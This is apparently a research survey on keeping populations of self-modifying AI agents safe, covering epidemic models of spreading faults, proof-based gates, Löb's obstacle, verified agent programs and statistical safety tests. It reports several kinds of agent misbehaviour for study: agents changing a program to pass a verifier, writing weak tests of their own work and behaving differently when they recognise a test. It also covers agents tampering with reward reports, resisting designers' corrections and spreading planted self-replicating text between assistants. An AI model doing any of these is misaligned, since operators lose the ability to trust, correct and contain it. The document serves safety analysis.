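The best-known result on hubs comes from Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001). They studied infections that nodes can catch again after recovering, in networks where most nodes have few links and a few hubs have very many. Spread depends on λ, the rate of infection along a link divided by the rate of recovery. In very large networks of this type, they found no threshold value of λ below which the infection died out. With an average of six links per node, the share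 infected was roughly 2e^(−1/(3λ)), or about 7% at λ = 0.1 and 0.25% at λ = 0.05. If every node had six links, a simple estimate puts the threshold near λ = 0.17, so the infection would die out at both values.

Hubs could explain why some infections stay rare but never vanish. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found this pattern in reports of 814 computer viruses between 1996 and 2000. Some types of virus had a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months, although antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks.

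However, the absence of a threshold depends on treating the network as infinite. *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* notes that finite networks do have a threshold, and a population of 1,000 agents is small. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* offers a more useful practical conclusion here, that successful protection has to take advantage of the uneven connections. For the company, that means checking the most widely loaded skills first.

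### Outbreaks in simulated populations

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures R among language-model agents. In its simulations, each person has an assistant with a private memory, and assistants can affect each other only through the documents their users exchange. The researchers planted a text designed to enter an assistant's memory and reappear in documents it wrote later. The larger simulations had 30 assistants, three planted documents and up to 60 time steps, with three runs per model.

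| Model | R, assistants affected by step 15 | R, affected in steps 16–30 | Share of assistants reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 90–100% |

R started above 1 for every model and fell as fewer unaffected assistants remained. The early figures are each based on only 19 to 30 assistants, and one Kimi assistant that passed the text to 19 others raises that model's figure. The researchers had also refined the text for each model, and an outside service restored it in each new document, so these values are weak evidence of how fast an accidental fault would spread.

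Of the affected assistants, 53% passed the text to nobody, while the 20% that spread it most accounted for 69% of transmissions. One document kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of the 30 cases in its run. In another run, a chain of cases stopped for 23 steps and then resumed because the affected documents were still in circulation. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended such an outbreak, since the next affected document could have put the text back.

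In smaller simulations, an assistant that read an affected document adopted the text 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the documents it read were affected. Limited exposure therefore restricted the spread more than resistance did. When the researchers pooled results across models, network measures such as density and average number of contacts did not predict how far the text spread. An operator probably has to observe which files agents actually read, because a diagram of which agents could contact each other may not be enough.

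*AgentWorm* (2026) reports higher figures, but they are projections. It assumes that each affected agent contacts five peers per cycle and multiplies that by measured success rates of 40% to 84%, which gives 2.0 to 4.2 new cases per affected agent per cycle. Even at the lowest success rate, its model settles with about 95% of agents affected if operators clean 5% of affected agents each cycle. By the same formula, cleaning half each cycle would still leave about 37% affected. These projections also assume that every agent has the same number of contacts and that a cleaned agent is as susceptible as before.

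### Team structure and the cost of containment

A fault can also harm a population without spreading, because other agents rely on the faulty one's work. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, measured this effect in six systems of two to five agents. They made one agent faulty at a time, either rewriting its profile so that it made subtle mistakes or inserting errors into its messages. The tasks were programming, arithmetic with hidden traps, translation and judging other models' answers.

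With a faulty agent in the system, average performance fell by 23.7% when work passed down a line of agents, by 10.5% when agents talked as equals, and by 5.5% when a higher-level agent oversaw others who discussed the task. Huang and colleagues think the higher-level agent helped because it saw several versions of an answer. But the faulty agent's role also differed between systems. In the lines, it was the programmer, and the later agents depended on its code. In one of the overseen systems, it was one of two debaters. Huang and colleagues did not test a faulty overseer, which could spread its fault to all the other agents if they obey it.

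Rewriting the profile is more like a bad change to an instruction file than inserting errors into messages is. With GPT-3.5, the two methods did about the same damage (11.4% for rewriting the profile and 12.1% for inserting errors), partly because the faulty agent gradually lost track of its instruction to make mistakes. With the more capable GPT-4o, rewriting the profile did more damage (18.2% against 11.3%). Both models are old, but the comparison suggests that a model that follows instructions better may also follow bad ones more consistently.

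When agents could challenge one another's messages and an extra agent inspected them, two of the more vulnerable systems regained up to 96.4% of the lost performance. However, defences that reduce the spread of malicious instructions through several agents can also impair cooperation, according to Wu and colleagues' summary of *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, a 2025 paper by Peigné and colleagues. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses that paper's title as the general name for this trade-off.

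If the company halves the number of agents that see each new skill, R falls by half for bad skills, but useful skills also reach half as many agents. Removing bad skills sooner, or making agents more selective about what they adopt, can reduce R without slowing the spread of useful ones. Both methods depend on recognising which skills are bad, so limiting exposure is most useful against faults that nobody has identified yet.

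### Where the comparison with disease fails

An operator who has identified a bad modification may be able to remove it from every agent at once, whereas people recover from an infection one at a time. Suppose nobody cleans individual agents, and each affected agent passes the certificate instruction to 1.5 others a day at first. About 83 of the 1,000 agents have it after three days, 288 after four and 644 after five, so if the operator removes it from all agents at once, the size of the outbreak depends mostly on how soon somebody notices it. The operator also has to find reworded copies, which a search for the original text could miss.

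Simultaneous change can also work against the operator. When an agent retrains the shared model, every agent that uses it receives the change at once. R does not apply in this case because the change does not pass from one agent to another.

Agents also rewrite what they copy, as happened with the surviving texts in *Mind Viruses*. In one simulation in *Epidemic spreading under mutually independent intra- and inter-host pathogen evolution*, a pathogen with an initial R of 0.25 had almost disappeared when a variant with R above 1 emerged and spread widely. That simulation used a mutation rate 100 times higher than another in the same paper, so it shows only that such a reversal is possible. Still, each affected agent is another chance for a rewrite, which is a reason to keep R well below 1. If 1% of adoptions produced a version with R above 1, the company's 10 new faults a day would lead to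 about 0.4 such versions a day at R = 0.75, but two at R = 0.95.

Copying can also weaken a change. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a version without the outside service, and assistants that held the planted text omitted it from 32% of the documents they wrote at the first step and about 65% at the next two steps. A skill library avoids this loss because its copies are exact.

The most important difference is that agents adopt a change partly because of what it tells them to do. In the same simulations, texts that asked for security-related actions reached 27% of GPT-5.6 Luna assistants, compared with 38% for a mixture that was mostly harmless. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 91% and 98%. R is therefore specific to a change and a population. The certificate instruction might have a high R among agents whose connections often fail but hardly spread among the rest. Competition between variants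 can then alter which changes remain.

### Estimating R in deployment

No published study appears to have measured R for self-modifications in a deployed population. Wu and colleagues treat R as something operators must estimate for each deployment, because a benchmark with one hand-over measures neither how often agents meet in practice nor how quickly they recover. Operators would have to record which files and messages each agent read, what it then changed, which agents later read the result, and when the change disappeared.

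With such records, the company could use the approach in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, which attributes each new case to the last document the assistant had read from an affected source. If all outbreaks die out, the company can estimate R more simply as 1 − 1/(average outbreak size), so an average of four agents implies R = 0.75. Both methods can count changes with a common cause as transmission. For example, two agents that meet the same failing server may each decide to turn off certificate checking, even if neither has seen the other's work.

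## Can a proof show that a self-modification is safe?

Lowering R limits the damage after a bad modification has started to spread. A gate that accepted only changes with a proof of safety might prevent some of that damage. The best-known design with such a gate is the Gödel machine. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaced the proof requirement with benchmark scores.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that starts with one program for dealing with its environment and another that searches for proofs. The machine can rewrite both. The proof searcher works from axioms (statements assumed to be true) that describe the hardware, the resources each operation uses, whatever is known about the environment, the machine's initial code, and a utility function that measures how well the machine is expected to do over the rest of its life.

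A rewrite goes through four steps:

1. The searcher runs short programs that write proofs. They can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording part of the machine's memory, so an invalid line cannot get in.
2. One of these programs also proposes a rewrite of the machine's code.
3. A checking routine tests whether the proof ends in the "target theorem", which states that, at a given time t, u(switch) > u(do not switch), where u is expected utility.
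4. If it does, and time t has not yet passed, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

An agent that doesn't switch continues to search, so a proof that switching is better also shows that it is better than waiting for whatever the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal relative to the given utility function, provided the axioms are consistent.

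No practical system works this way, partly because the search takes too long. It gives each proof-writing program a share of time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. With 10 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of 10⁻²⁰, so the search runs about 10²⁰ steps for each step of that program. At a billion steps a second, a single step of the program would take more than 3,000 years. The machine could in principle speed up its own search, but it would have to prove that the faster search was worth adopting.

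The axioms are probably a bigger problem. Axioms for the 1,000 coding agents would have to describe how a language model with billions of weights responds to any text, and what users, servers and other agents might do next. Schmidhuber also accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, whether because the axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory.

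### What Rice's theorem rules out

The company could ask for much less than a proof of higher utility. It might only want to know whether a changed agent ever sends data to a server without checking the server's certificate. No general method can answer even that question. By Rice's theorem (1953), if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

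The certificate example shows why. For any program M and input x, we can write a new program that runs M on x with no network access and then, if M finishes, sends data without checking a certificate. The new program breaks the rule exactly when M finishes. An algorithm that could always detect the violation could therefore also determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

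The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Schmidhuber considers its infinite domains irrelevant to a machine that encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. But finite memory helps little in practice, because even a program with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, possible states, which is too many to check one by one.

Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. It is easy to show that a program with no way to reach the network never sends data over it, and programmers can write more useful programs in a form that makes proofs easier. A gate also doesn't have to determine whether every change is safe. It can accept the changes for which it finds a proof and reject the rest, including those on which the prover runs out of time.

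Requiring a proof also blocks good changes. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes, of which 950 meet the specification, and the prover succeeds on 60% of those 950. The gate then accepts 570 good changes and rejects the other 380, along with all 50 bad ones. Agents could lose fewer good changes by proposing only changes that are easy to prove, but these may not be the most useful.

### The Löbian obstacle

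In the cases so far, someone outside the agent runs the prover and trusts it. A different problem arises when an agent must itself approve a successor that will make its own decisions by proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that build very similar agents, which build others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that the most straightforward way to formalise this is obstructed by a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

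Let T be a consistent set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let □φ stand for the statement "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this formula only when it already proves φ. If φ is a contradiction, this gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

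The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence ψ, built so that T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, and the two together give φ. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves □ψ → □φ. Since T also proves □φ → φ by assumption, it proves □ψ → φ. That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, then □ψ, and finally φ.

Suppose that agent A acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. It considers replacing itself with agent B, which is faster but follows the same rule and uses the same T.

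1. By reading B's code, A can prove that if B takes an action b, then T proves that b is safe.
2. To approve B, A needs to prove that if B takes an action b, then b really is safe.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, A needs □safe(b) → safe(b).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T already proves safe.

A can therefore approve B if it can prove in advance that each action B might take is safe, but not simply because B will require a proof each time. This limit is serious because the usual reason for building a better successor is that nobody can work out in advance everything it will need to do. The Gödel machine may face the same obstacle, since the value of a rewrite can depend on what a later proof searcher will approve.

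One remedy is to let A use a stronger theory than B, for example T plus an axiom that T's proofs are reliable. A can then trust B, but B needs a still weaker theory for its own successor, so each generation is mathematically weaker than the last. Another remedy, parametric polymorphism, leaves the number of remaining levels of trust unspecified, as a parameter κ, so that each agent can approve a successor of the same form. According to a comment on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such agents can always tile. It also describes agents that provably tile by meeting a fixed standard or improving on a fallback plan, but treats agents that look for the best possible plan as out of reach.

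Agents can also reason with probabilities instead of proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to such agents, and sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility. Trust of this kind leaves some chance of error, however. Limiting the length of proofs does not by itself remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited resources.

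For the invented company, the simplest remedy is to keep a fixed proof checker outside the agents and require a new proof for every change. The agents then cannot improve the checker, and people have to trust it for reasons other than its own proofs. These are minor drawbacks for most companies, so the Löbian obstacle matters mainly where agents control the checks that approve their own changes.

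### Which agents would keep their goals

An agent that can judge its successors might still have no reason to choose a good one. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked what an agent would do if it could rewrite itself freely and always chose the option it valued most. They found that the answer depends on how the agent values the future.

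| Agent | Judges future outcomes by | Predicts future actions from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Either policy | Adopts a goal that any outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its current goals | Its current policy | Is indifferent to changing itself, so may do so by accident |
| Realistic | Its current goals | The policy it will have then | Makes only changes that are harmless by its current goals |

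Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. If the agent discounts each later step by a factor γ, the change gives it a total value of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. A hedonistic agent therefore makes the change and stops trying to win at chess. A realistic agent declines because it predicts that its future self would play badly, and it judges that future by its current goal.

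The result for realistic agents assumes that they plan perfectly and know what each modification will do. Even under these assumptions, an agent that would not change its goal might still tamper with the chess program that reports its rewards. An agent that protects its goals will also resist its designers' attempts to correct them. It may even stop itself from exploring or learning if these lower its expected utility.

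Language-model agents do not plan in this idealised way, but an agent that edits its instruction file after a job without considering the effect on later jobs is much like the ignorant agent. It may write an instruction that stops its future self from checking certificates, even if it has no objection to checking them. Everitt and colleagues also point out that safety against self-modification is of little use if the original utility function is bad.

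### The specification gap

A proof shows that a stated property holds in a stated model of the world. The specification gap is the difference between what is proved and what people want. Either the property or the model may be wrong.

Suppose the company proves that an agent checks every server's certificate against a list of trusted authorities. The model assumes that nobody tampers with the list. If another agent adds a false authority, the proof is still valid, but the agent will now accept a forged server. Checking the proof more carefully would not reveal the problem, because the error is in the assumption about the list.

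The company could prove that a new specification is at least as strict as the old one, but that would not show that the old one was right. Koch observes that anyone judging a modification must hold some criterion fixed while doing so, although a later modification may change that criterion.

A specification for one agent can also fail to limit what a population of agents does together. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) give the example of an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and produces two successors. A rule that checks the successors separately gives each the same limit, so together they can spend 200. Restoring an earlier version of an agent does not recover money already spent. Zhu and Wang propose an external ledger that divides the remaining allowance between the successors and shuts off the original agent in the same step.

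They prove that their protocol preserves such limits if every protected action goes through the ledger's checks and the records are genuine and complete. Their prototype gave the expected decision in all 64 replays of 32 test cases, and they connected it to a modified Darwin Gödel Machine tool. However, the prototype does not verify who makes a request, so anyone deploying the system would have to ensure that this part of the proof's assumptions holds. The proof also does not cover other harms that arise when separately approved changes combine.

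### What proof achieves today

It is very hard to prove anything useful about what a language model will write, but much easier to prove what the code around it will accept. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to build self-improving agents that cannot break a given specification.

In this system, a planner model writes agent programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Every call to a language model must have an output contract, a condition that ordinary code can test. The program prompts the model and tests its answer. If the answer fails, the program prompts the model again with the conditions it broke, up to five attempts in the experiments. If every attempt fails, the program runs a fallback, ordinary code that the verifier has already proved will satisfy the contract.

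The contract therefore holds whatever the model writes. The verifier uses the contracts to check that the whole program meets the user's specification, and if the verifier cannot find a proof within a time limit, it rejects the program. The company can fine-tune the model without repeating the proof, because the proof does not depend on the model's weights.

One of SEVerA's tasks was to add notes to a program so that the Dafny verifier could prove it correct. Agents sometimes cheat by changing the program itself. The contract requires the output to be a readable program that differs from the original only in its notes, and the fallback returns the original unchanged. On the HumanEvalDafny benchmark, SEVerA solved 97.0% of the tasks without a violation, compared with 86.9% for the best baseline. Without the constraints, SEVerA changed the program or otherwise broke the rules in 5.1% of cases.

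Another benchmark, τ²-bench, tests customer-service agents that must follow company policies when they call tools. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, a small language model:

| Method | Retail: violations | Retail: requests resolved | Airline: violations | Airline: requests resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 76.3% | 11.3% | 68.4% | 13.2% |
| SEVerA without constraints | 10.3% | 49.4% | 25.5% | 44.7% |
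| SEVerA | 0% | 53.6% | 0% | 52.6% |

The proof predicts zero rule violations for every input, so that result does not depend on the size of the test. The evidence that constraints also make agents more useful is weaker. The percentages correspond to 52 retail requests resolved instead of 48, and 20 airline requests instead of 17, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The agents broke no rules but left almost half of the requests unresolved. The fallback supplied the final output in 15.6% of retail cases and 21.6% of airline cases, and by itself resolved only about 5% of requests.

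The guarantee depends on three things that Banerjee and colleagues assume but do not verify: that the user's axioms are true, that library functions fulfil their contracts, and that the translation from Dafny into Python preserves the program's meaning. The specifications also do not limit model calls, running time or cost, so an agent could comply with every policy and still run up a large bill. On another task, recovering formulas from noisy data, the system found a verified program for 33 of 35 problems and returned nothing for the other two.

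### The debate over guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of assurance to AI systems that act in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that people can audit. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm.

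The main argument for the framework is that tests cannot cover everything a very capable system might do. A simple program can also check a proof even if finding it took great ability, as Tegmark and Omohundro emphasised in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). People could therefore let an untrusted AI system search for the proof, as long as they trust the checker and have written the right specification.

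Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the physical world, which they cover at best as a rough approximation. The most serious threats involve systems, such as human bodies and societies, that are too complex to model well enough. Specifying safety is also difficult because nobody has a complete mathematical definition of harm.

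Supporters can reply that the model does not have to be exact. It can allow for more outcomes than will occur, and a proof that covers all of them also covers the real one. Monitors can detect events that the model rules out and switch the system to a safer mode. But a broader model makes proofs harder to find, so the gate rejects more good changes, and monitors help only if they detect the problem in time. No proof can establish that the real outcome is among those the model allows, and this is the main point of disagreement.

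The supporters' case is stronger than the critics' when a harm has to pass through a software interface, because engineers can describe the interface precisely and block other routes. SEVerA's tool rules cover harms of this kind. The supporters' case is weaker when the harm depends on how people respond, such as when a user trusts a misleading answer.

### A contract for one tool

The invented company could begin with the tool its agents use to connect to servers. It might write the following contract:

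| Part of the contract | Condition |
|---|---|
| Before the call | The agent supplies a server's name and a request |
| Permitted connection | The tool sends or returns data only if the server's certificate is in date, matches the name, and comes from an authority on the company's list |
| Fallback | In all other cases, the tool sends none of the request and returns an error |

The tool contains no language model and has no setting that turns the check off, so the proof should be fairly simple. The contract then holds for all 1,000 agents, whatever their instruction files contain. An agent that has copied the certificate instruction can try to follow it, but this tool will still refuse the connection. The guarantee depends on the code that reads certificates, on an accurate clock, and on the agents being unable to edit the tool or the list of authorities.

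Much of the harm remains possible. An agent with a command shell can connect in another way unless the company blocks every other route to the network. A server with a valid certificate can still supply malicious code. The agent that met the failing test server cannot finish its job, and since the contract sets no limit on attempts, it may keep trying. The contract also covers only the agents' own connections, so an agent can obey it and still turn off certificate checking in the software it writes for a customer.

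## How much can a finite set of tests show?

The company's proof does not cover some harms, such as the agent writing insecure software for a customer. For those, the company has to run the changed agent on sample tasks and infer how it will behave on others. The agent could pass every sample task and still have a surprisingly high failure rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails each task with probability p, independently of the others. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record would take a lot of luck, so the usual approach is to rule out every p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining p satisfies

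(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n tests with no failures.

After 300 clean tests, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a population that does 10,000 tasks a day could have up to 100 daily failures, and the company's agents could have up to 200 in their 20,000 jobs. A single failure in the 300 tests would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

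The rule also applies only if the tests are a random sample of the agent's real work. Suppose one job in 500 involves a server with an untrusted certificate. A random set of 300 tests has about a 55% chance of containing no such job, and the company would need about 1,500 tests for a 95% chance of including at least one. Near-copies of a task add little evidence, because an agent that passes one will usually pass the rest. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so good results may not carry over to real jobs.

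Passing every test is evidence only about the version tested. The company's agents make 20,000 revisions a day, so testing each one 300 times would take six million test runs a day. The company could skip most of those runs by assuming that small edits have small effects, but an edit as small as the one-line certificate instruction can have a large effect.

### Very low failure rates

For serious harms, 1% is far too high. Suppose the company wants at most one serious failure a year. Its agents do 7.3 million jobs a year, so it would need about 22 million tests without a failure, or three years of work by all its agents. To show that a system will average at most one failure in any given period, testers need three times as much failure-free work as that period contains.

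Two 1993 papers, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini, made the classic version of this argument for software used in systems such as aircraft control. A typical target for such software is one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that the software meets this target requires three billion failure-free hours, which would take one machine about 340,000 years and 1,000 machines about 340 years.

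Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of testing needed, but only if it is strong. Suppose someone initially treats all failure rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, they should give another s hours without one a probability of t/(t + s). A year without a failure therefore supports only an even chance of a second such year. A proof or a very simple design can justify more confidence, but most of that confidence then comes from the proof or design rather than the tests.

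### How risk accumulates over many changes

A gate's errors also add up over many changes. Suppose the agents propose 1,000 changes, of which 100 are harmful, and the gate misses 2% of the harmful ones. It catches all 100 with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 87%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the company would need a miss rate of about 0.05%. By the rule of three, to demonstrate that rate it would have to test the gate on about 6,000 changes known to be harmful, and the gate would have to catch them all.

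Even then, if the miss rate stays constant, a harmful change is almost certain to pass given enough harmful proposals. At a miss rate of 0.05%, the chance that at least one has passed reaches 99% after 10,000 harmful proposals. The expected number of misses stays bounded only if the miss rate falls fast enough that its sum over all harmful proposals is finite. If the nth harmful proposal passes with probability 0.02/n, the expected number grows slowly but without limit, whereas with probability 0.02/n² it never exceeds 0.033.

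A gate can lower its miss rate by demanding stronger evidence, but it will then reject more good changes. Suppose it gives every change a score and accepts those above a threshold. The scores of harmful changes follow a bell curve, and those of good changes follow the same curve shifted upwards by d standard deviations. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, then a gate with miss rate δ accepts this share of the good changes:

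Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + d).

For 100 harmful and 900 good changes, this gives:

| Miss rate | Chance that at least one harmful change passes | Good changes accepted, d = 1 | Good changes accepted, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 131 | 745 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 52 | 598 |
| 0.05% | 5% | 10 | 347 |

With weak evidence (d = 1), a gate that is reasonably safe over 1,000 proposals rejects almost every improvement.

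### A theoretical limit on safety gates

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) turns this trade-off into an impossibility result. Over an endless series of proposals, a gate's miss rates should have a finite sum, so that the total risk is bounded, and the shares of good changes it accepts should have an infinite sum, so that improvement never stops.

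If good and harmful changes overlap in the evidence the gate uses, the share of good changes it accepts is at most Cδ^β, where δ is the miss rate. C and β depend on how similar the two kinds of change look, and β is less than 1. If the miss rate falls as 1/nᵖ, with p greater than 1, the miss rates have a finite sum, which keeps the risk bounded. But under Scrivens's assumptions, there is a β for which pβ is also greater than 1, so the shares of good changes accepted have a finite sum too, and the gate eventually accepts almost no changes.

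The proof does not cover miss rates that fall more slowly but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(n ln² n). But for any finite number of proposals, Scrivens gives an exact ceiling on how many a gate can accept. If d = 1 and the miss rates add up to 1, a gate given 10,000 proposals would accept at most about 33, even if all were good. Given a million, it would accept at most about 87.

Scrivens contrasts such gates, called classifiers, with verifiers, which accept only changes they can prove safe. In the main example, a neural network steers a robot. Let m be the smallest distance between the robot's path and an obstacle, and let L be the most that the path can shift per unit of change in the network's parameters. The verifier accepts any change smaller than m/L, because the path then cannot reach an obstacle. It never accepts an unsafe change, as long as L is correct and the robot faces only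 the situations the proof covers.

The contrast is less sharp than it seems, because the verifier is also a rule that accepts or rejects changes based on their parameters. It avoids the limit because the region it accepts contains no harmful changes, so the overlap that the theorem assumes does not exist there. The result is therefore better understood as a limit on gates with ambiguous evidence than on everything short of proof. Scrivens also assumes that parameters vary continuously and accepts that the theorem may not hold otherwise. Edits to instructions and code are discrete, so the theorem is only an analogy for the company's agents, although the trade-off in the table applies whenever the evidence overlaps.

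The experiments in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, a companion paper by Scrivens (2026), have a similar weakness. None of 18 learned gates met both conditions for a robot controller with 240 parameters. One gate, trained once in advance, missed 37% of unsafe changes on average and accepted 42% of safe ones. Another, retrained every 50 steps, missed 2% of unsafe changes but accepted only 1% of safe ones.

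The verifier accepted all 500 changes it received, and none was unsafe. But those changes were about 30 times smaller than the standard ones for this controller. The verifier would have rejected practically all standard-sized changes, because a typical one would have been about 21 times too large. The experiment shows that very small changes can be safe, but not that the verifier would allow more useful changes than the learned gates.

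### Lower risk through more tests

A gate can also reduce its errors by collecting more evidence about each change. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test that the new version scores better than the current one. The operator sets a limit, such as 5%, on the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. The kth test may then use up this much of the limit:

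0.05/[k(k + 1)].

The allowed chance of error is 5%/[k(k + 1)] for the kth test, which is 2.5% for the first test, about 0.8% for the second, and so on. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), nearly all the terms cancel and the series adds up to 5%. The chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the 5% limit holds even when later proposals depend on earlier results.

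Suppose a change raises the average score, measured from 0 to 1, by μ. If the test may wrongly accept a change with probability a, and should miss a real improvement with probability at most b, this number of paired comparisons is enough:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/a) + √ln(1/b))².

For an improvement of two percentage points and b = 20%, that is about 51,000 comparisons for the first change and 144,000 for the thousandth. Better tests may need fewer, but the Darwin Gödel Machine tested each agent on at most 200 SWE-bench tasks.

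The thousandth change needs less than three times as many comparisons as the first, so an agent can keep improving at bounded risk as long as the amount of testing can grow. This is consistent with Scrivens's theorem, because more tests reduce the overlap that the theorem treats as fixed. The size of the improvements matters more. If μ halves, the number of comparisons quadruples, so the small gains of an already good agent take the most comparisons to confirm.

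The agents in a population also have to share one error limit. If each of the 1,000 agents had its own 5% limit, up to 50 of them could be expected to accept at least one change that is not an improvement. Dividing a single 5% limit among all of them raises the number of comparisons needed for each agent's first change to about 102,000.

The guarantee holds only if the test results are collected after the proposal is final, the definition of success stays fixed, and the agents cannot alter the evaluator. Even then, it covers only the score, so the certificate instruction could pass a valid test if the company measures only how many jobs succeed.

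In one simulation, programs adjusted their settings for a numerical calculation over 40 rounds. Under one of two accuracy requirements, programs that adopted any change that looked better on eight sample tasks made at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5% of runs. There is much less evidence from real machine learning. An image-recognition trial had only two attempts, one accepted and one rejected, and shows only that the procedure can be carried out.

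### When a test set can serve more than once

New tests are expensive, so operators will want to reuse the same held-out tasks. An agent may then keep changes because they suit those particular tasks. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies when held-out scores remain meaningful despite this reuse.

Wang and colleagues' answer depends on capacity, which they measure by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. If a family can label all the held-out cases in every possible way, one of its members will get them all right even if the correct answers are random. A perfect score on those cases is then no evidence of accuracy on new ones. They prove that an agent keeps a general guarantee of learning from limited data if and only if the capacity of all the versions it could turn itself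 into has a fixed limit.

One proposed rule accepts a change only if it passes two gates. First, the new version must belong to a family whose capacity is at most K, and this family must be chosen before anyone looks at the held-out results. Second, the measured error must fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is a margin large enough that, with high probability, the measured error of every version in the family is within ε of its true error. The old version's true error may be as much as ε lower than measured, and the new version's as much as ε higher, so a measured fall of at least 2ε + τ implies a real fall of at least τ.

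Because ε covers the whole family at once, the agent can reuse the held-out set to test any number of changes. But each accepted change must reduce the true error by at least τ, which limits how many can be accepted. If the error starts at 50%, the best version in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 40 changes.

The margin can also be very hard to meet. Suppose an agent may write any instruction of 100 characters, with 100 possible characters in each position, which gives 10²⁰⁰ instructions. By a standard calculation, about 93,000 held-out tasks are enough to measure all of them to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The gate would then reject any change with a measured improvement of less than 10 points. For changes to the weights of a large model, the set of possible changes is so much larger that the guarantee is probably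 useless in practice.

In numerical experiments, an agent that kept increasing its capacity ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for an agent following the two-gate rule (lower is better). The two-gate agent accepted a few early changes and then stopped. These results fit the theory, but large neural networks often work well on new data even with far more capacity than such theories allow. Wang and colleagues reply that hundreds of successive changes could add up to a risk that a single large model does not have. That is plausible, but these experiments are weak evidence that it happens to language-model agents.

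### Tests that agents write for themselves

The theories above assume that the agent does not control the tests. In practice, an agent that writes code often writes its tests too. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to improve programs that play five Atari games. In each of 10 rounds, the model could rewrite both the program and its tests. The researchers measured real performance in hidden games that sometimes behaved differently, for example by repeating an earlier action.

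All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the tests their own models had written, yet 15 did worse on the hidden games than random moves would have. On Pong, six of the seven programs got the lowest possible score. Some models never found a useful strategy, while others found one and later overwrote it. The hidden games differed from those the models could practise on, so the gap partly reflects unfamiliar conditions and not only bad tests. But an operator who saw only the models' own scores would have noticed neither problem.

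Stricter rules for these tests did not reliably help. Guo and colleagues tried forbidding changes that visibly weakened the tests and, separately, requiring each program to beat a trivial one. On the game Breakout, each rule gave worse results than no rule for four of six models.

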